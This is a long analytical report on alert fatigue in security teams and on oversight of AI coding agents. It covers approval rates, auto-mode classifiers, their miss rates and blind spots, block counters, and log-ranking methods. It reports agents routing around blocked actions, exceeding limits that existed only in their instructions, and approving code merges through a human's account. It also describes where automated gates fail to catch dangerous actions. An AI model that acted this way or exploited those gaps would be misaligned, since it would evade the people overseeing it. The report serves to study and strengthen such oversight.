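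Two further experiments by Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, make it less likely that poor writing was the whole problem. In the larger one, from 2025, five junior analysts thought aloud through 400 investigations, so the researchers could follow their reasoning without relying on written notes. The analysts often decided based on assumptions, without considering all the relevant evidence. In the smaller one, four other analysts used a tool that gathered the evidence for them. When they investigated real attacks, they collected everything relevant in fewer steps.

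If a log stored only "approved" or "dismissed", Moosmann's 60 correct decisions would all look equally good, including the about 38 without a valid reason. This matters most when someone reuses a decision. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the developers' traffic in case 2, but only one showed that a firewall rule for developers explained it. If a team turned the other ten dismissals into a suppression rule, it would not know whether to hide such traffic from every machine or only from developers' machines. A team that trained a classifier on the decisions alone would have the same problem.

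Recording a reason that names the evidence, such as "nightly backup job, approved by the database team", would help, but it would be sensible to require one only where it will matter later: when a dismissal creates a suppression rule, when an agent has sent data outside the company, or when a reviewer overrules a gate. At half a minute each, 200 reasons would take 100 minutes of the fleet's reviewing day, and hurried reviewers would probably write "looks fine".

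### Alert fatigue is not burnout

*Alert fatigue* is a decline in attention and response after many alerts that need no action. *Burnout* is a lasting exhaustion and detachment that comes from work. Writers on security often don't distinguish the two. Alahmadi and colleagues, for example, use "alarm burnout" for the tedium of checking alarms, which eventually dulls analysts' responses. This is closer to alert fatigue. The distinction matters because a break or a shorter queue may restore an analyst's attention, but will not help much if the analyst has stopped caring about the job.

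In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) propose detecting alert fatigue from three figures: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. They count fatigue as present when at least one figure exceeds a limit the SOC has set. This definition is too broad, because it can count a shortage of reviewers as fatigue. If the example fleet's detector produced its original 1,009 alerts a day, the team would leave 80% of them unread on its first morning, before anyone was tired. Only the fall in accuracy over a shift measures a change in the analysts, and measuring it requires alerts with known answers.

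A large study of alert fatigue comes from medicine, where software interrupts clinicians with drug warnings and reminders about overdue care. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder during a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The amount of work a clinician had made no clear difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

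These results suggest that clinicians were reacting to crowded visits and stale information more than to long days. If the same holds for people overseeing coding agents, ten prompts about the same folder in one session would be worse than ten spread over a week. Letting users approve a narrow class of actions once would then help more than a general limit on prompts.

The study is observational, however, and whether doctors accept a reminder is a poor measure of whether they made the right decision. Patients who trigger many reminders tend to have several illnesses, and a doctor may be right to ignore a reminder about a routine test while treating something urgent. A doctor may also be right to reject a repeated reminder that they have already considered. Ancker's records therefore show that clinicians responded less, but not how often this harmed a patient. The Anthropic testers faced a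 command known to be dangerous, so they provide more direct evidence of harm, although the setting was much less natural.

### What fieldworkers found in security centres

Analysts rarely tell a visiting researcher that they are bored with their work, so a group that included computer scientists and an anthropologist had students take jobs as analysts and keep notes on what they experienced. In *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues reported on six months in a corporate security operations center (SOC) and checked their explanation of burnout against notes from a university SOC. By the time Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues published *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (2017), the fieldwork had covered five SOCs over four years.

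Their model links four factors in a loop:

- **Skills.** Managers give unskilled analysts little access and little freedom to act, because they do not trust them with it.
- **Empowerment.** Analysts without that freedom must follow written procedures, even when a case does not fit them.
- **Creativity.** Analysts who only follow procedures never work out how to handle something new.
- **Growth.** Without new kinds of cases to solve, analysts learn little, so their skills remain low and the loop begins again.

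Sundaramurthy and colleagues argue that analysts burn out when this loop keeps getting worse. They feel that they achieve nothing, and the repetition exhausts them. The loop can also improve if a manager gives analysts a little more authority. They can then try new approaches and learn from them, which gives the manager reason to trust the analysts with more.

The number of alerts is not one of the four factors. It contributes indirectly, because repetitive alerts take up time that analysts could spend on work that teaches them something. The fieldwork suggests that even a small number of alerts can lead to burnout. By the researchers' account, the project's first fieldworker, a student, was frustrated and burned out within weeks while handling about 15 malware incidents a day. Each took about ten minutes of matching entries from 70 gigabytes of daily logs, so the whole task took only two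 or three hours a day. It was miserable because it demanded close concentration but no thought. "Burned out" is a loose description of someone a few weeks into a task, but the example is still evidence that volume is not the sole cause.

The researchers then wrote a program that gathered the same information in ten seconds. It freed the analyst for more interesting work, but the manager saw how easy the task had become and also assigned it to a compliance specialist. The specialist had never handled malware, did not consider it part of the job and found the program too technical. The program helped everyone only after the researchers redesigned it. According to Kersten and colleagues, the tools that Sundaramurthy's group built did not stay in use after the study. A company that automates most of its log review could expect similar side effects, especially if the remaining reviewers receive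 only the alerts that no program can explain.

### How SOCs measure their staff

Managers have to show their superiors that the SOC is worth its cost, and the easiest evidence is the number of closed tickets. Sundaramurthy and colleagues describe this as a conflict between doing what protects the organisation and doing what looks good in a report. In a composite portrait based on several analysts, one analyst closes the easy alerts and escalates anything that needs real investigation, because only the daily total matters.

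Half of the analysts who discussed performance measures with Kokulu and colleagues considered them ineffective, compared with one in ten managers. One analyst called the number of events useless because it usually includes false positives. Paying analysts per closed ticket rewards quick dismissals. In signal detection terms, this can move a reviewer's criterion without changing d′. A company that ranks reviewers by records closed per day should therefore expect more misses, even from well-rested reviewers. Fear has the opposite effect at some outsourced SOCs. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts there reported many doubtful alarms to customers because they worried about looking incompetent or incurring fines.

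Working as an analyst reveals things that an hour's interview does not, but it cannot show which factor causes which. In a loop, every factor is both a cause and an effect, so almost any unhappy analyst will fit the model somewhere. Even the loop's starting point is uncertain. In the 2017 article, it starts with managers who attend only to performance figures, which suggests that companies should change their performance measures. Thimmaraju, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Vicious Cycle Starts*, read the same theory as starting with people whose skills do not match the job, and want to intervene at hiring by changing job adverts. To find out which works, researchers would have to change one factor in some teams but not in others, and measure burnout before and after.

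### Recent figures on burnout, and the missing link to missed attacks

Thimmaraju and colleagues have not run that test. Their own data are 106 job adverts from late 2024, which cannot be used to tell whether anyone burned out. They cite Nepal and colleagues, who used several methods to study 35 people who respond to security incidents and identified workload, changing priorities, unclear goals, poor feedback and a lack of recognition as causes of burnout. Most of the causes other than workload would remain if half of the alerts disappeared.

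Good figures on the prevalence of burnout are harder to find. Thimmaraju and colleagues take theirs from industry surveys, including one from 2023 in which 71% of SOC analysts reported burnout. The company behind that survey, Tines, sells software that automates security work, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Burned-out analysts may also be more willing to answer a survey about their working lives, which would raise the figure, or may already have left the profession, which would lower it.

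Another 2023 survey, for the security company Devo, comes closest to connecting burnout with missed attacks. 83% of the IT security professionals surveyed said burnout had caused them or someone in their department to make errors that led to a breach. Ten colleagues who remember the same mistake would all answer yes, so 83% is not the share of organisations that had such a breach, let alone the share of staff who made such errors. Respondents also had to guess the cause of an error, often somebody else's, when a badly written rule or a lack of context might have explained it equally well.

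Sundaramurthy and colleagues state that burnout leads analysts to make poor judgements, but their study set out to explain burnout and did not compare error rates. Kokulu, Alahmadi and Moosmann did not measure burnout alongside missed attacks either. A company could measure both by slipping records with known answers into its review queue for several months, tracking each reviewer's hits and false alarms, and giving everyone a standard burnout questionnaire at intervals. The study would need many reviewers, or several companies working together, because a team of ten would provide little more than anecdotal evidence.

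Burnout may do more damage by making reviewers quit than by causing mistakes. Thimmaraju and colleagues cite industry figures showing that a SOC post takes seven months to fill on average. Only experienced reviewers know much of what makes a record easy to judge, such as which scanner belongs to which department or which agent runs a strange job every Friday. When one of them resigns, the others must investigate those records from scratch, unless the log includes the reasons for earlier dismissals.

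## What deployed coding agents show about their gates

SOC analysts sort alerts after the event, but a developer who works with a coding agent often has to decide beforehand, at a permission prompt. The company behind the agent can count these decisions, and Anthropic seems to have published more of these counts than any other company. In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approve 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. Refusals therefore fell from 7% of prompts to 3%, although Anthropic does not say whether it counted the same kinds of users and prompts both times.

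### What a high approval rate can show

Nearly all prompts concern safe commands, so the 97% approval rate is poor evidence for Anthropic's inference that many users click through prompts by reflex, though they may well do so. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, as in the example fleet, and a developer refuses 3% of the safe ones. That developer will approve 97.00% of all prompts if they never stop a dangerous command, and 96.99% if they stop every one. A perfect reviewer, who refused only the dangerous commands, would approve 99.99%. The approval rate therefore depends almost entirely on how often people refuse safe commands. Measuring attention requires inserting commands known to be dangerous, as in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

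Users are much more likely to say no when Claude Code shows them a plan, which describes its proposed changes before it edits anything. They reject 39% of plans. The rate is higher partly because many of these rejections are probably ordinary requests for a revision. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the option for turning down a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change.

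Still, people who reject 39% of plans are evidently reading some of them. A plan is easier to review than the latest in a long series of shell commands, because it comes before the work starts, uses ordinary language and often contains something to object to. A company might make better use of its developers' attention by asking them to review plans, but it would still need a check on the commands, since the agent can depart from its plan. In Claude Code, one of the options for approving a plan also switches on auto mode, after which the developer may see no more routine prompts.

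The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of 9% compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each action in advance to watching the work. That is a reasonable way to supervise edits, which the developer can reverse, but interrupting the agent can't recover a file it has already sent outside the company.

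An approval in a log may not come from a person. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial technology startup that required a second party to review code before merging it. In 71 of the 263 merges that followed, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

### Choices that remove the prompt

The approval rate covers only the prompts that users see, and many users have arranged to see fewer. Anthropic published these figures in August; the figure for allow rules dates from June.

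| Choice | How common |
|---|---|
| Wrote at least one rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Have used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Started with prompts switched off (bypass mode) | 25% of interactive sessions |

The share of users with a hand-written rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A rule's effect depends on its breadth. A rule for one test command removes a prompt that nobody needs, whereas a rule for every command that starts with `python` allows nearly anything, because Python can run arbitrary code. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear what these are percentages of. If they refer to all active users, almost everyone with an allow rule has a very broad one. If they refer only to users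 with a rule, about 24% of all users have a very broad one.

OpenAI has found the same habit among its own staff. A "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which gives no percentage. The paper recommends narrow rules, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests.

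Such a rule has much the same effect as suppression, but a developer chose it to save time, and the security team may not know about it. The log records the commands the rule covers only as `accept` from `config`, as it does almost everything the agent does in bypass mode. Even in that mode, rules that forbid an action still apply, and Claude Code still asks before it deletes a critical location such as the user's home folder.

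Anthropic recommends bypass mode only inside isolated containers or virtual machines, where an agent can do less damage. It does not say how many of these sessions ran in one, so the 25% can't be read as the share of sessions that were reckless. Either way, the 97% leaves out people who found prompts annoying enough to switch them off. A company that tracks its developers' approval rate should also track how many actions ran without a prompt, and under which rule or mode.

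### How the automatic gate decides

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a model's decision. In August 2026 it became the starting mode for individual and team subscribers, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended it to every plan. Suppose an agent in this mode is fixing a failing test. Each action goes through the following steps until one of them determines the outcome.

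1. **Allowlist.** The agent reads the test file. Reading and searching cannot change anything, so Claude Code allows them at once. It also applies the user's own narrow allow rules here, but sets aside the broad ones it recognises, such as a rule for all Python commands, until the user leaves auto mode.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent changes a line of source code. Claude Code allows this without calling the classifier, on the reasoning that the developer can review and undo the edit through version control.
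3. **Fast filter.** The agent runs a shell command. A model answers a single question, whether to block it, with yes or no and without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the command runs.
4. **Slower check.** If the filter answers yes, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Only this step can block the command.

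When the gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The gate blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hides the results of earlier actions because they may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Without the results of earlier actions, the classifier often can't determine where a target came from. If an agent cancels job 123, for example, the classifier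 may be unable to determine whether the agent looked that job up or guessed.

Codex relies more on its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. A second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. At the same proportions, the example fleet would produce 70 refusals a day, which its reviewers could read in about a third of their time. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, that sent a much larger share of actions to people. A small model approved about 90% of actions and referred the sensitive ones. At that rate, the example fleet would produce 10,000 referrals a day.

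### Fewer false alarms, more misses

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary tool calls by its employees, dangerous actions that Claude had attempted, and artificial attempts to send out private data.

| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
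| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40, but let more dangerous actions through. It receives only actions the filter has flagged and can only release them, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the filter missed. The two steps together still distinguish dangerous actions from ordinary ones better than the filter alone, so the check did more than loosen the criterion. On the real dangerous actions, d′ rises from about 2.9 for the filter to 3.6 for both steps, assuming bell curves of equal width. If Anthropic had used the filter alone and set it to block only 0.4% of ordinary calls, it would have missed about 41% of the dangerous actions.

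The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 30%. The 6.6% does not match any whole number of actions (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so it may be an average over several runs. Either way, the difference between 6.6% and 17% is only five or six actions.

A larger sample collected the same way would still leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on these actions, so the 6.6% probably makes the filter look better than it is. The classifier has also changed since March. In August, Anthropic reported that in tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after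 Anthropic strengthened it.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

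OpenAI's figures look similar. Its reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved, and refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. However, the two companies' refusal rates are hard to compare, because OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of requests to leave the sandbox, while Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of tool calls, possibly including many that the first two steps would have allowed anyway. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also measured misses only on artificial cases, and Anthropic's classifier did much better on its artificial cases than on the 52 real ones.

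At Anthropic's March error rates, the example fleet's gate would block about 400 safe actions a day and eight of the ten anomalies, for a precision of 2%. Reading a day's blocks would take the team two days. This precision is acceptable for a gate because a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once and takes up no one's time. But with precision this low, a single block is weak evidence of trouble. Vorwerck cites an analysis by a team at the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of session transcripts contained a block, as evidence that the classifier is useful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, however, a session with 26 classified actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so false alarms alone could produce the Gusto figure.

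### Counting blocks across a session

Claude Code therefore involves a person only when blocks accumulate. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, it stops relying on the classifier and goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

If false alarms were independent and each had a 0.4% chance, three given actions in a row would all be false alarms about once in 16 million times, so the limit of three would hardly ever be reached by chance. In practice, they are not independent, because an agent that meets a mistaken refusal often tries something similar and is refused again. A run of three still shows that the agent keeps trying actions the gate refuses, which is worth checking whichever of them is right. Trouble is also much more common in sessions that reach the limit, so the user is more likely to find a real problem than a developer answering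 a routine prompt.

In a long enough session, an agent can reach the limit of twenty through false alarms alone. At the same false-alarm rate, this takes about 5,000 classified actions on average, which an agent left running for days might perform. Codex avoids this by counting only recent refusals. According to OpenAI, it interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. If about 1% of reviews end in refusal, as in OpenAI's breakdown, 50 reviews contain an average of 0.5 refusals, so ten is far outside the normal range.

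A counter has to be part of the software around the agent. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* describes tests in which some agents had limits only in their written instructions. Those agents exceeded the limits, and one reached 67 rounds when its limit was 30.

The counter's main weakness is that it depends on the gate it is meant to back up. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, it will block three dangerous attempts in a row only 57% of the time. In the other 43%, at least one attempt succeeds before the counter alerts anyone. A team that wants an earlier warning could notify a security reviewer at the second block of a session when both blocks concern data leaving the company. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how often its counter stops a session or how many of those sessions contained a real problem, so there is little basis for judging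 whether three is the right number.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm at severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

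These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 in auto mode, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The ranking reverses whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions. Nothing suggests that it did, but the published figures don't rule it out.

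Users also choose their mode, and some choose according to the risk. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each command by hand when working on production systems. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because more of the work in them could cause it. A bias in the other direction is also likely, since agents in auto mode work longer between interruptions and have more opportunities per session to do damage. Anthropic also gives no session counts, so readers can't calculate how much of the gap could be due to chance.

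The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm, but it is some evidence that auto mode is not much worse than manual approval as people actually practise it. Randomly assigning consenting users to auto mode or manual approval for a few weeks would provide much stronger evidence.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues, at universities in Hong Kong and Zurich, tested auto mode independently in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a cluster that also held other people's jobs. The user's aim was clear in each request, but the exact targets often were not. For each request, they fixed in advance which targets the user had authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried out the requests in isolated containers with simulated tools. Another Claude model judged whether each of the 253 actions that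 changed something stayed within the authorised targets. A person checked 50 of those judgements and agreed with 44.

| Task | Unsafe actions | Share missed | Safe actions | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel old jobs | 32 | 53% | 57 | 11% |
| Delete old stored files | 84 | 93% | 4 | 25% |
| Delete old code branches | 22 | 77% | 10 | 20% |
| Restart services | 4 | 75% | 40 | 33% |
| All | 142 | 81% | 111 | 20% |

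The gate allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). Some of these never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder at the second step. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions. Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones.

The classifier also raised many false alarms. It blocked 32% of safe actions and 30% of unsafe ones, so across the whole test, a block gave almost no information about whether an action was safe. It did better on some tasks. When the agent was cancelling jobs, the classifier blocked 47% of unsafe actions and 11% of safe ones, a d′ of about 1.2. The overall result therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Deleting stored files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and without that task the miss rate would be 64% instead of 70%.

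Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Their ambiguous requests test the judgement about consent that Anthropic had found behind most of its misses, so both results point to the same weakness. A company should expect a miss rate near 17% where its developers name their targets precisely, and a much higher one where agents act on vague requests in shared systems. Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 30% to only 33%, a difference of about four tasks in 128 that could easily be chance.

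The test covered one model, one kind of risk and simulated systems, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The results of a newer independent test are less alarming but not reassuring. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 682 programming tasks that each invited a specific harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks under auto mode and in 19.7% without any approval step. They used non-Anthropic models for both the agent and the classifier, and the run without approval used different software to operate the agent, so neither figure measures Claude Code as Anthropic supplies it.

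Wu and colleagues think the problem is the evidence the gate is given. The text of a command doesn't always show what it will do, because the same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Their alternative runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, gives the approving model a short report of what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. In a test with matched pairs of dangerous and harmless tasks, the report reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 18% to 8%. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks in which the gate blocked a needed command from 62% to 1%, and moving the gate's criterion could not have improved both figures.

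The method works only if the copy is cut off from the network, because a rollback can't recall data that has already been sent. It also can't predict the effects of a command that behaves differently the second time it runs. But the reports are small, with a median of 0.9 kilobytes compared with 62.5 for the full trace, so a company could store one each time a gate fires. A reviewer would then see which files a command had changed as well as its name.

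## Tests of grouping, suppressing and ranking records

The example fleet's reviewers can read only 0.2% of the log, so they need software that sets aside the other 99.8% but still shows them the ten anomalies. Grouping is the mildest way to shorten the list, because every record still belongs to a line that a reviewer can open.

### Choosing what counts as the same record

Grouping software compares records by a *key*, a list of fields that must match. A reasonable key for gate firings is the agent, the gate, the rule that determined the outcome, and the target (the site, file or database that the action affects). If a record matches the key of an existing line, the software adds one to that line's count. Otherwise, it starts a new line. Each line also includes the times and number of targets shown below, with links to the raw records.

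If an agent that builds software makes 3,000 approved uploads in a day, grouping the records by agent, gate and rule reduces them to one line for the reviewer.

| Agent | Gate | Rule | Count | First | Last | Distinct targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build agent | Network | Allow uploads | 3,000 | 00:04 | 23:58 | 3 |

Adding the target to the key splits the line into three.

| Agent | Gate | Rule | Target | Count | First | Last |
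|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build agent | Network | Allow uploads | packages.example.com | 2,948 | 00:04 | 23:58 |
| Build agent | Network | Allow uploads | docs.example.com | 51 | 08:30 | 17:45 |
| Build agent | Network | Allow uploads | files.example.net | 1 | 14:22 | 14:22 |

The single upload to an unfamiliar site is now easy to find. The first table reflects it only in the number of distinct targets, which would be 2 on an ordinary day. If the agent normally used 400 sites, a rise to 401 would not alarm anyone.

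A key can also be too specific. If the target includes the name of a temporary file, 3,000 uploads produce 3,000 lines. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019), a system for ranking security alerts, removes details that change from one run to the next. It drops process numbers and timestamps, and replaces user names in file paths, so that `/home/user/mediaplayer` becomes `/home/*/mediaplayer`. For network connections, it keeps the external address and drops the internal one.

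For shared sites, the grouping key for an agent's records should include the account as well as the site's name. Many companies and strangers have accounts on the same code-sharing site, so a key with only the site's name puts an upload to the company's own account on the same line as an upload to an attacker's.

Even a good key can merge actions that differ. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that records with the same structure can have different meanings. As Wu and colleagues pointed out, a command's effect can depend on the project, so the key should also include the project.

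### What plain grouping saves and misses

Security teams often also group alerts by time. When the same event repeats within a set period, the software shows one alert and attaches the repeats to it. Van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues (2022) tested this in *DEEPCASE* while evaluating a more elaborate system of their own. Their data covered 10.5 million real security events from 20 organisations over five months, and analysts had assigned each event to one of five risk levels. The figures below come from about 7 million events in the last four months.

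| Grouping period | Alerts left to read | Reading saved | Events rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3,532,849 | 50% | 0.79% |
| 1 hour | 2,332,467 | 67% | 1.11% |
| 1 day | 855,798 | 88% | 1.34% |

The researchers gave every event in a group the group's most common risk level, so the last column counts the events that got the wrong level because most of their group had a different one. The percentages are small, but 0.79% of 7 million is about 56,000 events. Some of these errors were probably minor, since an event rated just one level too low also counted.

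Lengthening the period from 15 minutes to a day saves much more reading for a modest rise in errors, but an analyst must then either wait for the day to end or judge the group before all of it has arrived. One-day groups therefore work for reviewing yesterday's log but are useless for stopping an agent that is sending out data now.

An 88% reduction would also be far too small for the example fleet, whose reviewers would still have 12,000 lines a day to read. They therefore need a way to decide which to read first.

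### Comparing a gate with its own past

One reason to open a line is that its count is unusual. Suppose a gate that normally fires 40 times a day fires 75 times. If firings are independent and their average rate is steady, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean:

(75 − 40) / √40 = 35 / 6.3 ≈ 5.5

The count is 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, which would happen by chance on about one day in two million. The same 35 extra firings don't stand out in the fleet's total, which averages 100,000 and has a standard deviation of √100,000, or about 316. They raise that total by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

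Splitting the counts further does not always help. If eight agents each trigger the gate five times a day, an increase spread evenly among them is only about two standard deviations for each agent. A team should keep baselines at more than one level, such as per gate and per agent, because it can't know in advance where an increase will be concentrated.

The figure of 5.5 also overstates how unusual the count is, because gate firings tend to come in bursts. A script that retries one blocked address 35 times would explain the whole increase. If the gate's past counts had varied with a standard deviation of 20, a count of 75 would be only 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The team should calculate the standard deviation from the gate's own history, and compare Mondays with Mondays if the agents run weekly jobs.

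Adding baselines produces more false alarms. With 1,000 baselines and a limit of three standard deviations, chance alone would set off at least one alarm a day on average, even if the counts were perfectly normally distributed. A baseline also doesn't help detect a single harmful upload, which raises the gate's count only from 40 to 41.

### Scoring rare events

For single events, a team can score each firing by how improbable it was:

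rarity = −log₂ P(event | agent, task)

P is the share of this agent's past actions on this kind of task that match the event. Each halving of P adds one to the score. Suppose the build agent has made 5,000 uploads while publishing software. An upload to a site that received 4,500 of them has a P of 0.9 and a score of 0.15, while an upload to a site that received five has a P of 0.001 and a score of about 10. For a site the agent has never used, P would be zero and the score infinite, so the software needs to make a small allowance for new events. Counting one imaginary earlier upload to an unknown site gives a P of 1/5,001 and a score of 12.3.

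The conditions after the vertical bar strongly affect the score. Deleting a database table may be rare across the fleet but routine for the agent that resets test databases every night, and a score that ignored which agent acted would flag those deletions every night. Reading the payroll file is routine for the payroll agent, but someone should investigate if the build agent does it.

New but harmless work also scores high. Suppose the company moves its software packages to a new site. The first upload there scores 12.3, the same as a hijacked agent's first upload to an attacker's site. Because rarity is only half of the likelihood ratio, the reviewer needs other evidence to tell the two apart, such as a list of planned changes. If thirty agents switch to the same site on the same morning, a planned move is the likely reason.

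After 400 uploads to the new site, its score has fallen below 4. The software now treats the site as normal, but an attacker could make a harmful action seem normal in the same way, by repeating it. Hassan and colleagues limit this by counting each event at most once per machine per day.

An agent with little history causes the opposite problem. If it has taken only ten actions, a new action scores about 3.5, even though the company knows far less about this agent than about the build agent. A team could make it a rule to send a new agent's first few hundred actions to a person, until it has enough history for the scores to be useful.

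### NoDoze ranks an alert by the events around it

Uetz and colleagues found that ranking alerts by rarity alone did no better than chance. Hassan and colleagues' system, NoDoze, instead uses rarity to score the chain of events that led to an alert and followed from it.

In their example, a front-desk employee downloads ransomware, thinking it is a PDF reader, and the program contacts other machines on the network. When the computer slows down, a support technician runs a diagnostic tool that also contacts another machine. Each connection raises an alert, and the two alerts look almost the same. But in the ransomware's chain of events, a printing service starts a program to rewrite many files, which has never happened in the company before. In the technician's chain, the events are listing processes and searching a report, which happen there all the time.

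For each step in a chain, NoDoze divides the number of times the program has taken that kind of action on that target by the number of times it has taken it on any target. It multiplies these fractions together, along with weights for how usual it is for each program or file to receive or send data, and subtracts the product from one to get the chain's score. A single step that has never happened before makes the product zero and gives the chain the highest possible score. Longer chains would otherwise score higher just because they multiply more fractions, so NoDoze corrects for length.

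The researchers collected about a billion system events from 191 computers at NEC Labs America over five days. A commercial detector raised 364 alerts: 50 came from attacks the researchers staged, and 314 were false alarms. When its cut-off was set to keep all 50 real alerts, NoDoze removed 84% of the false alarms. This raised the share of alerts that were real from 14% to about 50%.

If that result held for the example fleet's detector, which flags 1,009 firings a day, including nine anomalies, a second stage like NoDoze would leave about 160 false alarms and the nine anomalies. The reviewers could read that many in a day.

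The method will probably do worse in practice, because the researchers chose the cut-off on the same alerts they used to report the result, and because staged attacks may be easier to tell from normal work than careful real ones. Even with a cut-off fixed in advance, keeping 50 out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 93%. The paper calculates its headline saving of more than 90 hours a week by assuming that each false alarm takes 20 minutes, but its own figures give about 88 hours.

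NoDoze also starts from another detector's alerts. Hassan and colleagues assume that this detector never misses an attack and that every attack includes at least one abnormal event. The first assumption is a strong one, because four of the eleven successful attacks at NCSA raised no alert.

Slow processing limits where such a system can be used. NoDoze and the software that reconstructs the chains took up to 200 seconds for 95% of alerts. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) also object in *Carbon Filter* that methods of this kind can take over a minute per alert. At a minute each, the fleet's 1,009 flagged firings would need a manageable 17 hours or so of computing, but all 100,000 would need about 70 days.

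### DeepCASE groups events by what came before them

DeepCASE, van Ede and colleagues' own system, combines grouping with context. A neural network learns to predict each event from up to ten earlier events on the same machine in the preceding day, and weights each earlier event by how much it helped the prediction. DeepCASE then groups events whose weighted histories are similar. An analyst reads ten examples from each group and labels the group, and later events that fit it receive the same label. Any event that fits no group goes to a person.

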